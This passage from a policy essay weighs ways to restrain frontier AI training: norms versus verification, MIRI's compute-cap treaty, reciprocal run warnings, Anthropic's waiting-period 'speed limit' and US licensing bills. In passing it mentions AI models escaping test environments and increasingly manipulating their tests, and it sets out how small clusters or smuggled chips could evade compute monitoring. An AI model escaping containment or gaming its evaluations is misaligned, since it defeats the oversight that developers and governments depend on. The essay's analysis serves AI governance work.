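| Public feeling | Support for preventing disease, but distrust of the research | Most Americans think AI is developing too fast |

AI's only advantage over embryo editing is that it has fewer actors. A norm is more likely to hold among a dozen companies than among a hundred clinics if both are equally tempted to break it, but the AI companies are more tempted because they have more money at stake. The embryo-editing start-up Preventive has raised nearly $30 million in total, while OpenAI takes in $50 billion a year, or about $30 million every five hours.

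The role of governments is probably an even bigger difference between AI and heritable embryo editing. Officials argue that their country must stay ahead of China in AI, but no treasury secretary says this about editing embryos. Governments also banned heritable editing before it had an industry, whereas AI developers became rich first. The American government has intervened in AI releases. In 2026, for example, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. But the government has not restricted how fast companies train new models.

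Public opinion is more favourable to restraint in AI than that record suggests. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most adults think AI is developing too fast. An open letter in 2025 calling for a moratorium on superintelligence drew over 50,000 signatures, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. But these views do not yet amount to stigma, because people can hold them and still use AI every day. Few parents would be as comfortable with having an edited child, which is perhaps why an embryo-editing company has to justify its work to investors and an AI company usually doesn't.

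### How a norm could still form

The best argument that a norm could develop starts with researchers, because frontier training depends on a fairly small number of skilled people whom every laboratory wants to hire. More than 1,200 employees have already signed a statement about pacing. If a few hundred of the most valuable ones promised to leave any company that broke an agreed limit, that company would lose people it could not quickly replace, however much it spent. The July letter contains no such promise, and Hubinger's decision to stay shows why it would be hard to get, since someone who thinks her employer is the most careful of the competing companies has a reason not to leave.

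The companies could also benefit from a rule that applies to all of them. OpenAI reportedly had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than its revenue for the quarter. A shared limit could let every laboratory spend less on the race without falling behind the others, much as common rules suited DuPont and the large chemical companies. Critics such as Gomez suspect this motive, and they may be right. Such a motive could make restraint last longer, but outsiders would then need a say in the rules to stop the laboratories from using them against competitors.

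Further accidents might change the politics. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom* describes how public anger at many different harms could make supporting AI companies a political liability, leading politicians to withdraw their support and regulate. Something like this happened to nuclear power in the United States. But in the essay, this outcome depends on governments not coming to see AI as a contest for national survival, and Bessent already talks about it that way.

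A norm would also need a line that everyone can see. The most promising one may be the response that OpenAI and Anthropic have already shown, in which a developer whose model breaks out of its test environment stops the training involved until outsiders have examined what went wrong. This is far narrower than a limit on the pace of AI, but it has a recognisable trigger, and on-site evaluators could report whether the company had really stopped. Nick Reese, a former homeland security official, suggests judging AI as people judge airlines, by how long they have gone without a crash. A laboratory might hide an escape more easily than an airline could hide a crash, so the rule would depend on the evaluators' access. It would also have to hold when the escape happens at a company that is behind its rivals and has the most to lose by stopping.

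## Combinations of norms and verification for frontier training

A rule requiring developers to stop training after a model escapes would combine a norm with a check by evaluators inside the company. Most other serious proposals for frontier training also combine norms with verification.

### How norms and checks help each other

In the earlier example of two laboratories, each gained 1 by racing, whatever the other did. Suppose a norm against racing reduces that gain by 0.6, through departing staff, bad publicity and guilt. The laboratory still races. Now suppose there is no norm, but rivals have a 50% chance of detecting a violation and then impose a penalty of 1. The expected penalty is 0.5, so the laboratory again races. With both the norm and the inspections, the expected loss from racing is 1.1, which exceeds the gain of 1, so the laboratory slows down.

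A norm also makes checks more reliable, because staff who share it are more likely to report violations. In the earlier example where 20 people know about a secret run, if a shared norm raised each person's chance of reporting it from 1% to 3%, the chance that at least one of them would report it would rise from 18% to 46%. Checks also strengthen the norm, because engineers who know that rivals are holding back can no longer tell themselves that someone else will build the dangerous model anyway.

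Norms and verification can also interfere with each other. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic now keeps its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters. This makes the models harder to steal, but fewer colleagues would probably notice a violation. Spying creates a similar problem. If engineers think that foreign inspectors work for an intelligence agency, they may see a colleague who talks to the inspectors as a traitor, even if they share her worries about the technology.

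A legal limit can also weaken a norm by suggesting that everything below it is fine. A researcher who used to hesitate over a risky experiment may stop hesitating once the law restricts only much larger ones. And a modest fine for exceeding the limit could look like a fee, as a fine did to the parents in Haifa.

### What each mechanism can reach

Inspectors can count chips, but they cannot see research on a new training method, which may be a page of mathematics that a researcher can test on a few chips. Law and professional norms have to cover research of this kind.

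| Part of AI progress | What can reach it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Chip counts, inspection and checks on declared work | Undeclared sites |
| Post-training | Evaluators inside the company | It resembles ordinary commercial use |
| Algorithms and small experiments | Law, professional norms and whistleblowers | They need few chips and few people |
| AI that does AI research | Evaluators who can read records of how staff use models | It resembles ordinary programming |

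Four designs cover different rows of this table: a treaty draft from MIRI, an agreement to give warning of large training runs, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and national licensing.

| Design | What it forbids | Who checks | What escapes | Who loses money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty draft | Large runs, large unmonitored clusters and some research | An international technical body, and both governments' own agencies | Ideas, and small hidden clusters | AI developers and chipmakers, heavily |
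| Reciprocal warning | Undeclared large runs | Monitors whom both governments accept | Small runs and new algorithms; declared runs go ahead | Almost nobody |
| Speed limit | Using a new frontier model to build the next one until a waiting period ends | Evaluators inside the company | Research by people and older models | Frontier developers, modestly |
| National licensing | Releasing, and perhaps training, a model without approval | A national regulator | Foreign developers | Domestic frontier developers |

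### MIRI's treaty draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last for decades. The paper defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. They would govern the coalition through a council that could later admit other members.

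The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Scher and colleagues kept both thresholds in the version they presented at a conference in 2026, though they expect negotiators to adjust them. The upper threshold is about a hundredth of what the largest runs probably used in 2025. Two openly available models from that year, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took four to five times as much compute to train as the draft would allow. Companies could keep running existing models.

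Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, the time such a cluster would need to reach the upper threshold is

10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

So there is no risk of one small cluster crossing the upper threshold. But it would cross the lower one in 18 days, so its owner could easily do a run that required approval without asking for it. Twenty such clusters, worth about $10 million, could together reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days if the connections between them did not slow them down.

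The low cap also makes large sites harder to check. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 700,000 of the 864 million chip-hours at the 400,000-chip site in the earlier example, so monitors would have to confirm about 99.9% of the site's work to rule one out. Slow connections between groups of chips would probably help more than better records, because an isolated group of 128 H100s would need more than seven months to reach the cap.

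Hidden chips are an even bigger problem. About 320 H100s could finish the forbidden run in 90 days. Even if the coalition found all but one in two thousand of the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China, the rest could still do the run. Scher and colleagues propose looking for hidden chips using sales records, power data, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

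Companies already sell models trained with far more compute, so a violation that small would not be a disaster in itself. The low cap leaves a margin for better algorithms. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a run at the cap could match the largest runs of 2025 after about four years. At a factor of 60, the top of Barnett's range, it would take just over a year.

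This is why the draft would also ban research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, while allowing specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The team gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By one estimate, this single idea cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

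The ban on research would depend heavily on researchers' own norms. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. But if each of 10,000 researchers had a 0.1% chance of breaking the ban each year, ten would break it in an average year. Most would discover nothing important, and they would have trouble testing an idea at scale without chips. The cap and the research ban therefore protect each other.

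Researchers would have to see the ban as legitimate, though, and the draft gives them little reason to. Szilard could not get all his fellow physicists to withhold their papers on fission, even with a war approaching. A government can punish researchers who publish, but it would struggle to find out what researchers tell each other in private.

### Who would control the controllers

The most serious objection to the MIRI draft is that it could concentrate power. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that the system for enforcing a global pause would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* raises the related concern that international restraint would often concentrate power and centralise AI development, and might involve unwise concessions to authoritarian governments.

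Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the treaty's powers. They reply that the current path is worse, because a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They propose limiting abuse by defining the inspectors' powers narrowly, sharing control among several countries and publishing more about how the system works.

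This reply is only partly convincing. A handful of people could control a superintelligence only if it obeyed them, and MIRI expects that it would not. The comparison therefore matters most in the scenario that MIRI considers less likely. The reply also treats the draft as a single package, although some parts are much more intrusive than others. The research ban involves checking what tens of thousands of researchers think about and whom they talk to, which would tell a government far more about its citizens than counting chips in a data centre. An authoritarian member of the council would already have experience with this kind of surveillance. Most of the danger of tyranny therefore comes from the research ban, which also keeps the cap useful for longer than a few years.

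### The argument for a compute cap

A cap on training compute is the central part of the MIRI draft, and a government could adopt one without the rest. The case for it goes roughly like this:

1. Much more capable AI could cause a catastrophe that nobody could reverse, and developers do not yet know how to prevent it.
2. Building such AI will take very large training runs.
3. Governments can find the chips that such runs need and check what they are doing.
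4. If the United States and China agree on a cap, they can get everyone else to keep to it.
5. The cap would do less harm than the danger it removes.
6. So the United States and China should agree on a cap.

Many experts accept some version of the first premise. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. The argument requires only a modest probability of such an outcome, so even fairly optimistic people can accept it.

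The third premise is not yet true of work inside data centres, but could become true after some years of serious effort. The fourth is plausible while so few companies make advanced chips, because the coalition could refuse to supply countries that stayed out. Scher and colleagues would add sanctions and, as a last resort, more forceful ways to disrupt a project. Nuclear safeguards suggest that such pressure works on most governments but not all.

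One objection to the fifth premise is that a cap would cause deaths by delaying medical progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, suggests that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 10% and a cap would halve it. With a world population of about 8 billion, the cap would save 400 million lives on average. About 60 million people die each year. If better AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year cap would lead to 60 million deaths, so it would still be worthwhile. But if the chance of extinction were 1% and the cap still halved it, the cap would save only 40 million lives and would not be worthwhile.

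These figures leave out future generations, which would strengthen the case for the cap, and any harm from enforcing it, which would weaken that case. They are also based on the assumption that the cap would stop medical progress that depends on better general models. Existing models and specialised ones could continue to help, so the actual loss might be smaller. People who reject the fifth premise usually think that the danger is small, that the halt would never end, or that its enforcers would become a danger themselves.

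The second premise is the weakest, because better algorithms and post-training keep reducing the need for large runs. If algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 a year, then after three years a legal cluster of 16 chips could match today's forbidden run in about ten weeks, instead of the five years it would need now. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan may rely too heavily on training that needs large amounts of compute.

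The premise has also weakened since they wrote. They argue that governments must act before anyone trains an AI that can substantially automate AI research, because afterwards a treaty would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that by May 2026 Anthropic's model wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Writing code is only part of research. But if existing models can find better algorithms, a cap on new training runs will not stop the search for them, and a shortage of skilled people will no longer limit it.

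The argument also leaves out what to do if China refuses. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. An agreement between the two countries that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years before another country caught up.

### Warning each other of large runs

Daley's proposed agreement would require much less, because the United States and China would only have to declare large training runs and let monitors check them. In the earlier example of a 90-day run, governments needed two months to agree on a response. If a country had to declare such a run 30 days before it started, its rival would have four months before the model was finished.

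Developers would pay little beyond the cost of the monitoring, though they might lose the chance to surprise their competitors. However, a declared run still goes ahead. A government that learns of a rival's plans may start a larger run of its own, so warnings could speed up the race they were supposed to slow.

One answer is to agree in advance on what should follow a warning. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks that negotiators should leave aside how fast AI may advance and settle when to brake. Wagman used to run Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing. She suggests watching for signs such as:

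- a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- unusual growth in the compute a developer uses
- methods that make it harder for people to see what their models are doing

Developers would slow or pause specified work when the agreed signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than the safeguards. The two governments would not have to trust each other or share many values, because neither gains from losing control of its AI. Cheating would only have to be easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that keeping the agreement was the better choice.

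This is a good answer in principle, but it turns a warning system into a conditional limit on training, with the same verification problems. Most of Wagman's signs are visible only inside a company. A government might also dispute whether its own developers had reached one, just as OpenAI never confirmed whether its breach had reached the "critical" level in its own rules. Warnings alone are easier to agree on and would at least give monitors some practice.

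### Where American and Chinese talks stand

The two governments have begun with an even smaller step. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to create a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. China's commerce ministry said the first dialogue took place as part of that month's trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

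The United States and China describe the talks differently. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the White House calls them a dialogue on "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry calls them an AI dialogue about risks and benefits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the next round to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary mentioned neither.

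Bessent wants either government to be able to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. By 17 November the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, writing for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. If a Chinese model broke into an American power company, for example, a warning from Beijing would help only if Washington had some reason to believe it.

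The US and Chinese governments had planned their next round of AI talks for November. Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 10 November that there had been technical-level conversations but nothing to announce. A week later, the governments still had not given a separate date. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as set for that month, and neither side appears to have announced since then that it took place.

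The channel is far from a limit on training, but it could help prepare for one. It covers accidents, not the plans that a reciprocal warning would cover, and it involves no inspections. The Washington think tank IFP recommends that the American government use the dialogue to develop joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. Gilad Abiri suggests in Caixin that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. These topics are easier to raise because neither requires either side to slow down.

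A real limit on frontier training would require a better offer to China. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal. The export controls on chips could serve as such a threat, but only if China believed that the United States would relax them in return for a deal. Amodei (2026), by contrast, wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the controls (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), which would give China less reason to agree.

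### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

In September, Amodei proposed three steps, each a broader agreement than the last: evaluators inside one company, limits among democratic countries, and a deal with authoritarian ones. He does not insist that the steps be taken strictly in order, and he expects some to be much harder than others.

In November, Amodei added a speed limit to his proposals. He wants a law that would make developers wait before they use a significantly better frontier model to improve the next one. The limit is aimed at recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor. No model can do this yet, but Amodei thinks one might in the near future.

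BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has started with a waiting period of 14 days, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone. During this period, staff can still use the new model for safety and security work. Anthropic also postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January at the earliest to improve its safeguards. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments and not permanent commitments.

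The length of the wait matters a great deal if AI ever does most of the research. If each generation of models helped to build the next and training took no time, the wait would set the maximum number of generations in a year.

| Waiting period | Most generations in a year |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 4 |
| 9 months | 1 |

A 14-day wait would stop only an extremely fast chain of improvements. Major models now come months apart, so the wait would take up a small part of each development cycle. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests allowing AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months ago. Under such a rule, the public would usually get a model before its developer could use it for research, so outsiders would have time to find its faults.

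AI Futures Project points out that the rule has little effect if AI is not much help with research, and a large effect if it is. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself therefore have less reason to oppose the rule than a cap, because they would expect it to have almost no effect. Hospitals and drug companies could also use a new model immediately. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei puts the typical time for a drug to get through the approval process at seven to eight years, so a wait of two or three months before AI can be used to improve AI is short by comparison.

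Frontier developers would lose some revenue if they released their next models later, but a law would affect them all. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading when the company announced its measures. Other news may have contributed, but investors do not seem to have expected the 14-day wait to cost much.

Evaluators would have to look at what staff do with a model and decide whether that work counts as improving the next one. The exemption for safety work makes this much harder. Much of the research that makes a model more obedient also makes it more useful, so a company could call most of its research safety work.

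AI Futures Project developed a clever reply for a related rule, which would reserve part of a company's compute for safety research. The company would have to publish the results of that research and most of the code. It could still use the reserved compute to improve its models, but its competitors would get the same improvements for free. The drawback is that researchers might avoid testing safety methods on the company's best models, to keep the designs secret. A similar rule for the exemption would not end all disputes, but it would make cheating much less profitable.

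As long as the wait is voluntary, it is mainly an attempt to start a norm. Amodei says that when candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, those companies quickly become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this a "cool dynamic" but thinks that Anthropic also encourages others to race by trying to lead. The waiting period gives rivals a precise practice to copy, which the September calls for a slowdown did not. But a rival that copied it could also choose 14 days, which would set about the weakest possible norm on waiting.

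### Licences and resident evaluators

A national law could make the waiting period compulsory. Amodei also wants legislation to require risk assessments, outside testing, resident evaluators and limits on models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities. According to Parekh, the testers would be able to block a company's internal training as well as its releases. In June, Amodei had asked only for the power to block or deter releases, as in aviation safety.

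Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals from members of Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What stands out | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | A federal regulator that can block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
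| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Approval before a developer releases an advanced model | A developer may use a model internally before it seeks approval to release it |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, and power to limit the growth of capabilities | Most measures would start only after 18 months |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to restraining frontier training. Its evaluators would work for the government, so a company could not end their access when it disliked a report, as Anthropic and OpenAI can with the outside evaluators they now admit. The liability rule would discourage developers from hiding faults from the evaluators, because they might still have to pay for the damage. But most of the law takes effect only after 18 months, which is a long delay in this field. If the compute needed for a given capability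 falls by a factor of 3 a year, it will have fallen about fivefold by then.

A licence also needs a standard. AI Futures Project describes one in which independent assessors estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe and the government sets a maximum, for example 1% a month. Three companies at that limit for a year would together have about a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. The group admits that this is enormously high, but it chose the 1% limit because it thinks development at full speed would be worse. Such estimates are also very subjective, so companies would press the assessors for lower ones, and a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked.

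Licensing would delay American frontier developers and raise their costs, while their foreign competitors would need no American licence to train. Critics often complain that the United States would therefore only be helping China. AI Futures Project replies that slower American progress would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and fewer advances to steal. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back.

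How much time the United States can spend on precaution depends on the size of its lead. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If American progress slowed to half its current speed and Chinese progress did not change, a six-month lead would last a year and a twelve-month lead two years. If China slowed too, the lead would last longer. A national law could therefore provide some time for precaution without giving up the lead, but probably not the decades that MIRI wants.

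American politics is a more immediate obstacle. Most Americans would probably welcome slower development. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI is advancing too fast. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but President Trump rejected a slowdown in September and could veto a bill. Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of each house.

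AI Futures Project recommends starting with domestic rules and extending them abroad as soon as possible. A domestic regulator could train inspectors and learn which records reveal a violation and how companies try to evade the rules, without showing a rival government anything. An international agreement would still need its own checks, because China would not take an American regulator's word that American companies were complying. But the United States could offer China checks it had already tried on American companies.
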